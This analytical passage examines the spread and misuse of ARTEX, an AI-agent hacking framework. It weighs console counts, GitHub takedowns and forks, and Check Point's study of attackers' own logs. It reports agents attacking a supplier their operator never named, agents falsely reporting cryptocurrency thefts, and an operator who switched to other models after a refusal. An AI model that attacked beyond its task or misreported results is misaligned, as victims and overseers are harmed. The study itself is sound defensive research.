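However, Censys's category is broad enough to include ScopeSentry, Autumn-27's other program. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* repeats Censys's description of ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of ScopeSentry, which gives ARTEX a list of the machines it has found. A company testing its own network would have good reason to install both. TechRadar writes that the 155 servers were running tools "commonly used in cyberattacks", which is fair for Cobalt Strike but misleading for a server where the only other tool was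 ScopeSentry.

CyberStrikeAI was on 70 of the 155 servers. Censys also found PentAGI, HexStrike AI and another framework, RedAmon, alongside ARTEX. Cutler wrote that operators "appear to be using multiple agent frameworks side by side". Poireault mentions an Indian government warning about one group that used ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI against financial and cryptocurrency businesses. But a researcher comparing frameworks would also install several, so finding them on a server does not show that anyone has used them in an attack.

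Censys found 32 servers with open directories (folders anyone can view in a browser) that held tools for various stages of an attack. These tools included stagers, small programs that fetch a larger one onto a hacked machine, and implants, which stay there to keep the attacker's access open. One operator had exposed an entire home folder, including a history of typed commands, according to TechRadar.

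These files are stronger evidence of hostile use than a second framework, because many of them are only useful on a machine that someone has already broken into. But penetration testers also use such tools, so the best evidence is a file that identifies a victim. CrowdStrike uncovered the attacks on South Korean banks partly through open directories containing the attacker's prompts and session histories. TechRadar reports that Censys later traced the directories' exposure to mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings.

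Forty-three servers, some possibly counted above, had software for relaying or reselling access to language models. A relay, or gateway, receives a request and passes it to one of several models. Reseller software also tracks and bills each customer's use. Such software could help an ARTEX operator switch quickly to another account or model after a company blocks one. Poireault sees this as a sign that access to models is becoming part of attackers' infrastructure. But many ordinary AI businesses run gateways, and the presence of one on the same server as ARTEX does not show that ARTEX sent requests through it.

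At most 230 of the 1,465 servers had another threat tool, an open directory or gateway software, even if no server had more than one of these, so at least 1,235 (84%) had none. Their operators could be curious students or attackers who keep each tool on a separate server. The scan cannot distinguish between the two, so the 10.6% figure is not an estimate of the share of operators who are criminals.

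Headlines about the scan claimed more than it found. TechRadar wrote that copies of ARTEX had leaked "for anyone to use", and TechCrunch reported that more than 800 deployments were reachable without a password. Alum points out that Censys had not described any way around the login or any default passwords. A visitor who finds an exposed console may get no further than its login page.

### Consoles online at the same time

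Check Point's figure of 2,557 covers systems that "currently or previously" hosted an ARTEX console, according to Gibson (2026) in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*. Like Intezer's 8,427, it is a running total. Censys took a snapshot, so its 1,465 should be compared with the 1,608 systems Check Point found live. Those two figures differ by only about 10%. Alum reports that Hunt.io, a third company that searches for attackers' servers, found about 1,300 consoles in November.

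On 22 November, Shadowserver found just under 3,700 exposed copies of the 15 AI attack frameworks it scans for, and ARTEX made up around 70% on most days that week. That is about 2,600 ARTEX consoles, 60% to 80% more than Censys and Check Point had found live less than three weeks earlier. Some of the increase may come from differences between the scanners.

Shadowserver also reported around 4,200 exposed frameworks on 23 November. Intezer's figure for the final week of its data is also about 4,200, but neither figure confirms the other, because Shadowserver counted all 15 frameworks on one day, while Intezer counted only ARTEX over a whole week.

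A weekly count is higher than a daily one because it includes consoles that were online for only part of the week. About 3,000 of the 4,200 consoles in Intezer's weekly count had already appeared in earlier weeks, so 3,000 is a rough estimate of how many were online when the week began. Adding the roughly 200 copies of the fork AntiFox brings Shadowserver's daily count from 2,600 to about 2,800. That is within about 10% of the Intezer estimate, although the two organizations collected their data independently.

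| Who counted | Period | What the number covers | Consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 3 and 4 November | Online at the time | 1,465 |
| Censys, without the two blocks | 3 and 4 November | Distinct-looking deployments | about 815 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Online at the time | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Published 5 November | Online then or earlier | 2,557 |
| Shadowserver | 22 November | Online that day (calculated from its ARTEX share) | about 2,600 |
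| Intezer | Week to 24 November | Online at any time that week | about 4,200 |
| Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | Every console seen | 8,427 |

### Why the running totals still disagree

Check Point published its total of 2,557 on 5 November, while Intezer's total of 8,427 includes data up to 24 November, so some of the gap is later growth. Intezer's total as of 5 November can be estimated from the weekly figures in The Hacker News.

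Intezer's total would have been roughly twice Check Point's on 5 November, the day Check Point published. Intezer found 831 consoles from before the withdrawal. Adding 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week for the four weeks from 8 October to 5 November gives a total of about 4,400 to 6,000. Counting back from 8,427 at the same weekly rates raises the lower end to about 4,900.

Check Point must have stopped collecting data before that. If it stopped a week earlier, Intezer's total would have been between about 3,600 and 4,700, still at least 1,000 higher than Check Point's. The two totals would match only if Check Point had stopped between about 17 and 21 October. That seems too early, because Check Point found more live consoles than Censys did in November, and the number was rising. The difference in dates explains much but not all of the gap.

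Duplicates could explain some of the remaining difference, since Intezer counted addresses, so a console that moved was counted more than once. If Check Point merged these duplicates, its total would be lower. But if its "systems" are also addresses, moves would inflate both totals and do little to explain why Intezer's is twice Check Point's. Removing the two blocks of identical servers, as Censys did, would not close the gap either, because it would cut Intezer's total by at most about 650 and probably reduce Check Point's too.

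The way a scanner recognises ARTEX can greatly change how many consoles it finds. Alum reports that Hunt.io found about 1,300 consoles by their page title but only 19 by looking for ARTEX's name on the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Censys used the page title and files that the console's page loads. Intezer searched by icon, which should catch more of the renamed forks. But Censys did find some renamed versions, and 80% of the consoles with a readable title in Intezer's count had the original Chinese interface, so renamed forks are unlikely to have doubled Intezer's total.

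A more likely cause is a difference in how often each company scanned and how far back its records went. If a console is online for three days, a scanner that visits its address once a week has a three-in-seven chance of finding it, while one that visits every day will find it. Half of the consoles in Intezer's count were reachable for less than 8 days, so a company that scans less often or starts late could permanently miss many of them. Intezer avoided a late start by using Validin's old records.

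This would also explain why the snapshots agree better than the running totals. A scanner that recognised every ARTEX console but scanned rarely could get the number online on a given day about right and still have a running total that was much too low. If it recognised only half of the consoles, its snapshots should be about half the true number too. The companies could test this by comparing their lists of addresses. If most of the consoles missing from Check Point's list were online for only a few days, infrequent scanning would be the main reason for the gap.

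### Which figure to use

The best estimate is that about 1,500 ARTEX consoles were online in early November and between 2,600 and 3,000 in late November, so the number online at one time at most roughly doubled in three weeks. Comparing Censys's 1,465 with Intezer's 8,427 would wrongly suggest almost sixfold growth.

A defender checking old network logs needs every address in the running total, because an address that hosted ARTEX for two days in October may still appear in the logs. Intezer's list would be more useful for this, although many of its addresses will since have passed to other customers of the same hosting companies. A hosting company looking for current misuse needs a recent snapshot.

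None of these figures include consoles hidden behind firewalls or on private networks, and Gibson reports that there are probably many. Alum calls every published number "a floor" because scanners also miss renamed versions. The numbers are a reasonable floor for installations online at one time, but not for users, since one person may have set up hundreds of the consoles Censys found.

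## Why the removal did not stop the spread

When Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, hundreds of servers had already run it and other people held copies that its author could not delete. The number of consoles online kept rising for at least six weeks afterwards. The removal clearly failed to stop the spread. There is much weaker evidence that it made ARTEX spread faster, although The Hacker News concludes that it had the opposite of its intended effect.

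### How copies survive a deletion

According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, when an owner deletes a public repository, the site makes the oldest active public fork the new parent and attaches the other forks to it. People then send proposed code changes to that fork. The page covers the edition of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, but an older copy of GitHub's general help pages contains much the same rule.

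Forks stay public whether the owner deletes the original repository or makes it private. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) notes that visitors get the same "not found" page in either case, so outsiders cannot tell whether Autumn-27 deleted the code or hid it.

When an owner deletes a private repository, GitHub also deletes its forks, which it does not do for public repositories. If Autumn-27 had kept ARTEX private from the start and shared it with a few testers, deleting it would have removed the testers' forks from GitHub, but not the copies on their own computers.

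The licence also limited what Autumn-27 could do about the forks. YAC News reports that ARTEX came out on 26 July under AGPL-3.0, an open-source licence. This licence lets anyone copy, change and pass on the code, provided they share their source code under the same terms. An author cannot withdraw that permission from people who follow the conditions.

A copyright complaint can remove a whole family of forks at once. In November, GitHub processed one from the games publisher Take-Two against 3,007 repositories connected with an unofficial attempt to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026). Autumn-27 had no similar claim against people who followed the licence. A complaint might have worked against a copy that broke the licence, such as a modified version whose seller refused to give buyers the source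 code.

Even a strong legal claim may not be enough to keep code offline. ALPA, a French group that represents copyright holders, has repeatedly asked GitHub to remove the code behind Movix, a pirate streaming site. Van der Sar reports in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* that the latest round cited a Paris court order and removed 38 forks. A fresh copy with recent updates was still online afterwards.

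### What GitHub allows

GitHub could have removed the ARTEX forks itself, but its rules are permissive toward security tools. The company revised them in 2021 after a month of public discussion (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021). One stated goal was to encourage "dual-use" security research, which can help both defenders and attackers.

GitHub's rules forbid using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example to deliver malicious programs or manage command-and-control servers. The definition of technical harm covers damage, downtime and data loss, but only where the content had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring".

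ARTEX had such a purpose, at least nominally, because its author released it for security testing. A fork can claim the same purpose by telling users to attack only systems they have permission to test. The rule therefore works best against a page that delivers malware directly to victims, and applies much less to a program that someone downloads, installs elsewhere and then uses for a crime.

The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub makes an exception for code that attackers are abusing actively and widely, which it may put behind a login and, as a "last resort", disable or remove. By mid-November 2026, when the FBI issued its alert, there was a good case that ARTEX qualified. Yet the English translation was still gaining forks on 20 November, so GitHub had not removed it by then. A login requirement would have stopped few people, since anyone can open an account, but it might have given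 investigators a record of who took the code.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) gives the company's reasons for tolerating such code. It argues that researchers learn a great deal from the source code of programs that generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and use that knowledge to detect malware. The work on ARTEX supports this argument. ReversingLabs could describe how the agents avoid blocks because it had builds to examine, and Intezer could count consoles because it knew the program's icon.

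But a research team needs only one copy and could get it privately, whereas a public repository makes the code available to everyone. GitHub also wrote the rule when exploit code was of limited use to someone who did not know how to run an intrusion. ARTEX supplies part of that knowledge, so the 2021 compromise now allows more harm, even if it helps researchers as much as before.

### The translation, the forks and the paid edition

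The most popular copy is an English translation that appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. According to YAC News, Censys estimated that the original collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its ten weeks online. The translation gained roughly ten times as many in less than seven weeks.

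These numbers overstate the growth in use, because forking a repository takes one click and does not install the software. Probably only about 1,600 of the exposed consoles Intezer counted had the English interface, fewer than one for every four forks of the translation.

Star counts are no better a guide. Before the withdrawal, Intezer's search found 831 consoles for a project with at most about 2,000 stars, or more than two consoles for every five stars. The translation had fewer than one console for every ten stars. Much of the translation's audience was probably reading the code, following the news or saving a copy in case the page disappeared. The comparison is rough because some operators hide their consoles and others install ARTEX without starring or forking it on GitHub.

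Other forks have continued the program under its own name or a new one. YAC News mentions one whose maintainer describes it as a continuously updated open-source version of Autumn-27's code. If that is accurate, the project continued to receive updates after the withdrawal, though no longer from its original author. Some of the 11 fork families that ReversingLabs identified use harmless-looking page titles, which makes them harder to find with scanners that search by title.

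There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. The FBI and Google both mention it, but neither names its seller, according to YAC News. Autumn-27 said that ARTEX would become closed source, but that is not evidence that the same person is selling ARTEX PRO. Someone else could be selling a version of the public code.

One widely downloaded copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control the computers of people who installed it. The copy was a ready-to-run package on a public software registry. YAC News cites a research note that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published on 6 November. The note relies on an independent researcher's disclosure to The Hacker News. The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

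The registry recorded about 9,000 downloads of the package, but only 62 internet-facing installations, fewer than one for every hundred downloads, were running the tampered build between 2 and 4 November. Some users must have hidden their installations or already deleted them, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads. Censys found 1,465 exposed consoles of all kinds at almost the same time. If both searches covered the same servers, about 4% of those consoles were running the tampered build.

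Withdrawing a program can make this kind of trick easier. While the author's page is up, a cautious user can download the program there or check another copy against the original. Once the page is gone, a newcomer has to decide which stranger's copy to trust. That might put off some would-be attackers, but it also puts penetration testers at risk, and their computers may hold confidential information about their clients' weaknesses.

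### Why distributors keep their copies online

For the technology news site 404 Media, Cox interviewed two people who were hosting versions of ARTEX. One uses a pseudonym and the other is the chief technology officer of an AI marketing company. Both knew that criminals were using the program and refused to take their copies down.

The pseudonymous host argued that deleting the repository would remove "the maintained version and its fixes, not the capability". They accepted that the harm the FBI described was real. They told Cox that ARTEX automates much of the manual work in a penetration test, which makes it useful and also means that some people will misuse it. In their view, the crime is entering a system without permission, whoever does it.

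Any host can argue that deleting its copy would make little difference while the others stay online, and this is true of a single copy. But together the hosts are a large part of why the code is so easy to get. If all of them deleted their copies, people who had already saved ARTEX would still have it, but newcomers would have to look harder. Fixes to the program also matter because they keep it working for attackers as well as testers.

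On 3 November a user wrote on the project's public page that someone had attacked their service with ARTEX, and asked the marketing executive to take the project down or restrict it until it had safeguards. He answered that it would stay up, pointed to terms of use that require authorisation, and suggested contacting law enforcement, which the user had already done. Such terms make the host's position clear, but they have no effect on an operator who intends to break the law.

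He also told Cox that tools like ARTEX have changed how fast hacking is and how much skill it takes, cutting some work from days to hours. He concludes that defenders need to understand the tools and have signatures, the patterns that security software can use to recognise them. Cox notes that defenders have used open-source attack tools for decades to find weaknesses before criminals do. Metasploit, one of the best known, remains a standard tool for testers although Russian state hackers have also used it.

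How well the comparison with Metasploit holds depends on who gains most when hacking takes less skill. An experienced tester could already do much of what ARTEX does and mainly saves time. A novice criminal gains new abilities. A small company with no security staff could also benefit by finding its own weaknesses, but an attacker needs only one that is still unrepaired, and repairing them takes skill that ARTEX does not necessarily supply.

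Open copies have allowed research that helps defenders. In the experiment at Baldur, Joensen ran his own code on the server that hosted the console. An attacker who points ARTEX at a prepared target may therefore put their own server at risk. Researchers could have discovered this with a privately shared copy, but a small Danish firm might not have received one.

The same experiment showed a danger for lawful users. The agents readily considered companies that resembled the target but were outside the test. Joensen explains that in an ordinary penetration test, one of the client's old web addresses may now lead to another company's server. A framework told to cover all the client's addresses could attack that server, even though the tester has permission only from the client.

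### Did the removal backfire?

The main evidence that the removal made ARTEX spread faster is that Intezer found far more new consoles per week after 8 October than in August. But the removal had that effect only if fewer consoles would have appeared with the original still online. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and any estimate depends on how one assumes growth would have continued.

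Growth was already steep in September and may have reached roughly 500 new consoles a week by the time of the withdrawal. The table compares three possible growth paths from that point with the 7,596 consoles that appeared between 9 October and 24 November.

| Assumed path without the removal | New consoles by 24 November | Apparent effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the average for September and early October, 135 a week | about 900 | about 6,700 more |
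| Constant at 500 a week | about 3,350 | about 4,250 more |
| Two more weekly doublings, then constant at 2,000 a week | about 12,400 | about 4,800 fewer |

The lowest path is hard to believe because it requires growth to collapse just as ARTEX became famous. The other two are both plausible but lead to opposite conclusions about the removal's effect, and an equally reasonable path between them would show no effect. The console count therefore cannot establish how the removal affected the spread, but it does show that the removal did not stop it.

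Publicity is a strong rival explanation. CrowdStrike published its post about the South Korean bank attacks one day before the withdrawal, so anyone who installed the program the following week could have been reacting to either event. Many people would have heard of both in the same news story, and weekly figures cannot separate the effects of two events a day apart.

Later warnings kept ARTEX in the news. On 20 November, the English translation gained a fork about every two minutes, or roughly 720 that day if that pace held, compared with an average of about 150 a day since 8 October. The increase came six weeks after the removal but only one week after the FBI's alert, so the alert and the coverage that followed are a more likely cause than the removal alone. However, one day is limited evidence, and forks are a poor measure of installations.

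Intezer found at least 900 new ARTEX consoles in each of the weeks following the removal from GitHub. Curiosity created by the removal should have faded over that time, so something else must have kept bringing in new operators, such as further publicity or recommendations from existing users. Operators who moved their consoles to new addresses would also have kept the weekly figure up.

The removal may also have led researchers who wanted to study ARTEX to download it sooner, since nobody knew how long the remaining copies would stay up. If so, it increased the number of consoles without increasing the number of attackers.

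The translation cannot have been the main cause of the growth, although it looks like the best evidence of a backfire because it appeared on the same day and became far more popular than the original. By the earlier estimate, at least 5,900 of the consoles that appeared after the withdrawal had the Chinese interface. Those consoles alone amount to roughly 880 a week, well above 500.

Knowing where the Chinese-language copies came from would help explain the removal's effect. Some operators probably installed code they had downloaded before 8 October, while others used a fork. Changes that a fork's maintainer made after that date would identify some of the fork users. If most new consoles were running the last version that Autumn-27 published, they probably came from old downloads or unchanged copies. If most had later changes, the forks had become the main source, and removing them might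 have slowed the spread.

The removal broke links to the original page, which must have stopped some people who were only mildly curious, but it also gave others a reason to save or share the code while they could. Overall, it most likely slowed or sped up the spread only slightly, because ARTEX was already spreading fast and good copies were available the same day.

### ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

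The other prominent withdrawal came on 26 November, when ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, a framework it had acquired two months earlier. ThreatBook said that attackers around the world were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, and that it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites.

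Unlike Autumn-27, ThreatBook announced a replacement, a closed-source edition with more features that it offers through its RedAgents product to "verified enterprises only". The restriction lets ThreatBook vet its customers, which it could not do with an open-source release. It also helps ThreatBook commercially, because the company no longer has to compete with a free version of its own product. ThreatBook may have made the change for both reasons.

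The restriction to verified enterprises leaves out some lawful users, possibly including students and independent testers, and a fork is their obvious alternative. ThreatBook told users to question the safety and reliability of forks. The company has its own product to sell to these users, but the backdoored ARTEX package shows that the warning is reasonable.

The Hacker News reports that CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars. Those figures come from an archived copy of the page dated 10 October, so the totals were probably higher by the time of the removal. Independent forks were still available on 30 November, four days after ThreatBook's announcement, so a company with lawyers and a paid successor had run into the same problem as a single developer.

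It is too early to tell whether this withdrawal will change how many people use CyberStrikeAI, because Intezer's data ended on 24 November, two days before the announcement. The preceding weeks could still provide a comparison with ARTEX, since CyberStrikeAI's code stayed public for seven weeks after ARTEX's disappeared. If new CyberStrikeAI consoles multiplied at a similar rate over that period, ARTEX's growth after its removal would look much less remarkable.

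Intezer probably has the weekly figures needed for this comparison, but they would not settle whether the removal backfired. ARTEX received more press attention, and ThreatBook's purchase of CyberStrikeAI may have changed how many people trusted or noticed that program. A similar growth rate for CyberStrikeAI would weaken the claim of a backfire, but slower growth could mean that fewer people had heard of it.

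### Going after the servers

Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product, has a similar problem with criminal users. Its owner, Fortra, has worked with partners against servers that run unlicensed copies. This approach does not depend on finding every copy of the program, because an attacker who keeps a copy indefinitely still needs a working server to direct an intrusion, and a hosting company can switch that server off.

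The same method could remove many ARTEX consoles quickly, whichever fork their operators had installed. About 650 of the 1,465 consoles that Censys found were in two blocks at two hosting companies, so those companies alone could have cut the total by 44%. An operator could rent another server but would have to set up ARTEX again, and any records on the old server might help investigators.

Complaints would have to be processed quickly, because half the consoles in Intezer's count were reachable for less than eight days. Two weeks of processing would often give the operator time to leave. Hidden consoles would go unreported unless investigators found them while examining an attack.

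ARTEX is also harder to take down by legal means. An unlicensed copy of Cobalt Strike infringes Fortra's rights even if its operator has not attacked anyone. ARTEX's licence lets anyone run it, so running a console is not in itself an infringement. To act against one, a hosting company would need evidence of an attack, or terms of service that ban the software. A general ban would also affect penetration testers and researchers.

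Unlike Autumn-27, Fortra can also revoke licences for its software. It revoked every Cobalt Strike licence after a breach of its own systems, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fortra Revokes Every Cobalt Strike License After an ‘AI-Driven’ Attack* (2026). The company is preparing a version that rejects the old licences and plans to send customers new ones. Existing installations of the previous version keep working in the meantime, so even a seller with licence keys cannot stop every running copy at once. Revocation also does not affect copies whose users have disabled the licence check.

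## What attackers' own consoles recorded

Check Point found ten ARTEX consoles whose operators had left the whole database open to the internet. The databases held the operators' instructions, the agents' messages and the history of each attack, so the company could compare what attackers asked for with what they got. The agents broke into a range of systems with little help, but much of the data they stole was useless, and some agents reported thefts that never happened.

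Check Point Research published the study *Hacking on Autopilot* on 5 November 2026. Leaving the database open is a much worse mistake than exposing the console, which usually shows a stranger only a login page. The ten consoles were 0.4% of the 2,557 systems that Check Point found had hosted ARTEX at some time, and they may belong to fewer than ten operators.

### What the operators asked for

Most of the operators wanted money and were not set on a particular victim, according to Gibson. They used the agents to target cryptocurrency services, payment companies, online gambling sites and businesses that sell unofficial ways to install iPhone apps. Some asked for cryptocurrency, and others for gaming accounts or certificates developers use to sign apps. Some wanted to take gambling websites offline.

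Several of these targets operate illegally or in a legal gray area. An unlicensed casino is less likely than a bank to call the police or hire an investigator, so attacks on such targets probably seldom appear in incident reports. The consoles are useful partly because they recorded attacks that the victims might never have disclosed.

The operators did little once they had set a goal. Gibson reports that they mostly checked on progress, asked whether the agents had got into a target yet, and occasionally changed the priorities. In one campaign, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages while working on 292 objectives, an average of almost 1,400 per objective, and the operator gave no instructions after the first ones.

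The Chinese-linked spies whose transcripts CrowdStrike recovered were more involved, intervening to tell the agents when to take particular steps. ARTEX allows both ways of working, so how much humans control an attack depends on the operator as well as the software.

### Three hundred certificates and three that worked

One campaign can be followed from its goal to its outcome. An iPhone normally runs an app only if the developer has signed it with a certificate from Apple. Unofficial signing services sell the use of these certificates to people who want apps that Apple's store does not carry. Someone who steals a working certificate could sell it or use it to sign a malicious app.

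The operator told ARTEX to attack ten of these services. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the study, reports that the campaign ran from 14 to 29 October, starting six days after Autumn-27 withdrew the code. The agents looked for weak passwords and flaws in the services' web applications, and found enough of both to steal more than 300 certificates and the passwords that unlock them.

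Only three of the hundreds of certificates collected over two weeks passed a check and could be used to sign apps. Antipov does not explain what was wrong with the others. Many had probably stopped working before the agents found them, because certificates expire and Apple can cancel those it catches in unofficial use. A thief who knew this trade might have tested the first few before collecting more.

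The models processed 36 billion tokens during the campaign, at a cost of about $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate. The study's published figures are not enough to determine whether the operator made a profit, which depends on what a certificate sells for and how long it lasts before Apple cancels it.

### Thefts that had not happened

The campaign with 292 objectives was an attempt to steal cryptocurrency. The operator told the agents to send USDT, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, to a wallet the operator controlled. After four days the wallet was still empty, although some of the agents had reported successful withdrawals.

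Antipov explains that the agents had misread replies from the services they were attacking. When a program asks a cryptocurrency service to make a payment, the service may reply that it has accepted the request, which does not mean that any money has moved. The agents treated this reply as proof of payment.

This kind of error limits how far researchers can trust the logs. An agent that is wrong about a payment can also be wrong about a security flaw, so some of the 230 findings the agents reported in this campaign may be false. Even if all of them were real, they could cover at most 230 of the 292 objectives. That leaves at least 62 objectives (21%) with no finding, and the agents got no money from any objective.

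Neither Gibson nor Antipov gives an overall failure rate for the ten consoles. The cryptocurrency campaign shows that false reports occur and can continue for days when nobody checks, but not how common they are.

While looking for a way into a wallet that held about $600,000, the agents came across an open interface that revealed the keys to the cloud storage of a company that distributed iPhone apps. The keys let the agents change the company's files, and Antipov reports that they overwrote some. Overwriting files could have allowed an attacker to replace the apps that the company's customers installed. The owners restored the original file, and there was no recorded theft.

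This was a supply chain compromise, an attack on a supplier that can reach the supplier's customers. According to Gibson, the agents found the opportunity and carried out the attack on their own. Their operator had asked for money and may not have known this company existed.

### What the campaigns cost

| Goal | Duration | Cost | What the agents took | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App-signing certificates | 14 to 29 October | $700 to $1,500 | More than 300 certificates | 3 |
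| Gaming accounts | 5 days | $180 to $360 | More than 190,000 sets of login details | About 6,000 (estimate) |
| Cryptocurrency | 4 days | No figure given | No money | Nothing |

The gaming campaign had the best return. Its operator sent the agents against 13 websites that trade in hacked accounts for *Honor of Kings*, a Chinese mobile game. The agents found more than 190,000 sets of login details, and a check of a sample suggested that about 3.3% still worked. According to Antipov, the researchers used that rate to estimate that the operator could get into about 6,000 accounts, which works out to a cost of three to six cents each.

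The price was so low partly because other criminals had already stolen the accounts and collected them in one place, so the agents only had to break into the shops. Taking the same accounts from players one at a time would presumably cost much more.

The certificate campaign used 36 billion tokens at a cost of $700 to $1,500, or about two to four cents per million tokens. The price may be low partly because ARTEX resends a lot of text, and many model companies charge less for text they have recently processed.

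At that rate, the spies would have paid less than $60 for the 1.4 billion input tokens that, according to Trent, their agents used for planning in one intrusion. The comparison is rough because the spies also used a second commercial model, whose price is unknown.

The cryptocurrency campaign used only 167.5 million tokens, according to Antipov. That is about 420 tokens, or around 300 words, for each of its 400,791 messages. This seems too little if every request included the history of the job, so the total may cover only the text that the models wrote. If so, the token counts don't show that this campaign was some 200 times cheaper than the one against the signing services.

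The $700 to $1,500 covers only the tokens. An operator also has to pay for a server and perhaps for internet addresses to hide behind, and someone has to sell whatever the agents steal. Even so, almost any criminal can afford a few hundred dollars for several days of continuous attacks.

### Which models the attackers used

Chinese models are the most common on ARTEX copies run by attackers, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominates, according to the FBI's alert of 13 November. The bureau says this is because the models are capable enough for the work, are relatively cheap, and showed no sign of refusing it.

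In the ten open databases, models from the Flash family appeared most often, and operators had set up American models on only three of the ten consoles. Gibson reports that the researchers saw refusals only while an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

The two accounts are probably not independent. The FBI credits outside research for its statement about models, and it cites one of the same sources for an attack in which agents used exposed cloud keys to alter an iPhone app distribution service. Check Point's study describes the same kind of attack. The FBI was therefore most likely repeating Check Point's result, possibly with support from one other source, rather than making its own count.

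Ten consoles are also a small sample, and the results could change substantially if a few operators had made different choices. The hacker who attacked the South Korean banks used Claude, so American models have been used in serious attacks.

Like ordinary Chinese programmers, many operators may have picked DeepSeek because it was easy to buy and they already knew it. This is a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's lead than the three the FBI gives. Four-fifths of the consoles with a readable title in Intezer's count had a Chinese interface, and American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models from China. The databases recorded which models the operators used, but much less about why they chose them.

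The switch away from Opus 5.5 is more direct evidence that refusals matter. It shows that a model company can lose a customer by refusing without stopping the attack. Refusals might still slow an attacker down if the replacement model is less capable, but we can't tell how much from one case.

### Whose databases were open

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers could read only the databases that operators had failed to protect. Those operators may well be careless in other ways, and may not notice that the certificates are worthless. More careful attackers could be getting better results from the same software.

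An exposed login page is weaker evidence of carelessness than an open database. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, an article for the cloud security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) write that ARTEX's console was reachable from the internet by default. Many operators never restricted access, and the original login details often still worked. McCarthy and Ramati add that attackers who use these frameworks tend to hide their own activity poorly.

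Skilled groups make such mistakes too. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the spies' server exposed their tools and target lists as well as the transcripts. The server was exposed intermittently, while the ten databases were open in full. According to CrowdStrike, the same group broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, though no government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

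The choice of which campaigns to publicise may add further bias. Three working certificates out of 300, or a thief who ends up with an empty wallet, make a good story. A campaign that stole a few passwords and stopped would be less likely to reach the news. But Check Point sells protection against attacks, so it has a commercial reason to make ARTEX look dangerous. Its reports of failure are more believable because they go against that interest.

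### Does ARTEX make unskilled people dangerous?

The FBI believes that ARTEX helps unskilled attackers hack, and news outlets have repeated the claim. ABC News, for example, describes ARTEX as automating hacking "even for people with minimal computer skills". The FBI cites outside research for its claim, including the source it also used for the attack on the app distributor. The warning about unskilled attackers and the record of their failures may therefore come partly from the same study.

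Trent's summary of CrowdStrike's alarming October report on the spies describes one operator directing agents against more than 200 organisations within 11 days. Trent also notes that the group has been active since 2021. Its campaign therefore shows how much ARTEX can add to the reach of experienced hackers, but does not show that it can turn a beginner into one.

The ten databases recorded what the operators typed, which is not enough to establish how skilled they were. An expert who trusts the agents and a beginner who does not know what else to ask for could both write one sentence and wait. The operators in Check Point's study had at least managed to install the program, connect a model and choose targets with something worth stealing. Some knew enough about the underground market to go after signing services, which most people have never heard of.

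Comparing the two groups suggests that skill still matters a lot. Both relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. The spies told their agents which machines to look for and when to act, and they got into government ministries. The cryptocurrency thief gave no further directions and earned nothing. The comparison is far from fair, however, because the spies had succeeded once they could read a ministry's files, while a thief who breaks in still has to get the money out.

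Evidence about other AI tools points in the same direction. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported on an attacker, probably one person or a small group, who used AI to break into systems for profit. It argued that such tools let beginners carry out attacks they could not have managed before. Cisco Talos examined a wider set of people who used AI for hacking and found that the sophistication of their work varied greatly with their own knowledge. AI can improve the work of both beginners and experts without making it equally sophisticated.

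The danger an unskilled operator poses also depends on whether it is measured by the attacker's profit or the victim's harm. The cryptocurrency campaign failed completely for its operator, but the company that distributes iPhone apps still had to repair its files, and its customers were briefly at risk. An operator who doesn't understand what the agents are doing may even be more likely to cause such damage, because nobody stops the agents when they stray from the goal.

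On this evidence, ARTEX probably lets people with modest skills break into large numbers of poorly protected systems. There is much less evidence that they can get into a well-defended organisation of their choice, or reliably make money once inside.

### An AI system against ten professionals

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what agents can do when competent people run them. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published a comparison between ten professional penetration testers and several AI systems, including their own, ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX. All of them looked for weaknesses in the same live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission.

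ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted eleven vulnerability reports, of which nine (82%) were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The five-day gaming campaign is thought to have cost at most as much as six hours of a professional's work at that rate.

The other six AI systems did less well, and most of the professionals beat existing frameworks such as Codex and CyAgent. ARTEMIS divides its work among several agents, as ARTEX does, but nobody has run the two side by side. The ARTEMIS result therefore shows what a well-designed framework could do with the models of 2025. Models have since improved, so an ARTEX operator today may have a more capable one than ARTEMIS had.

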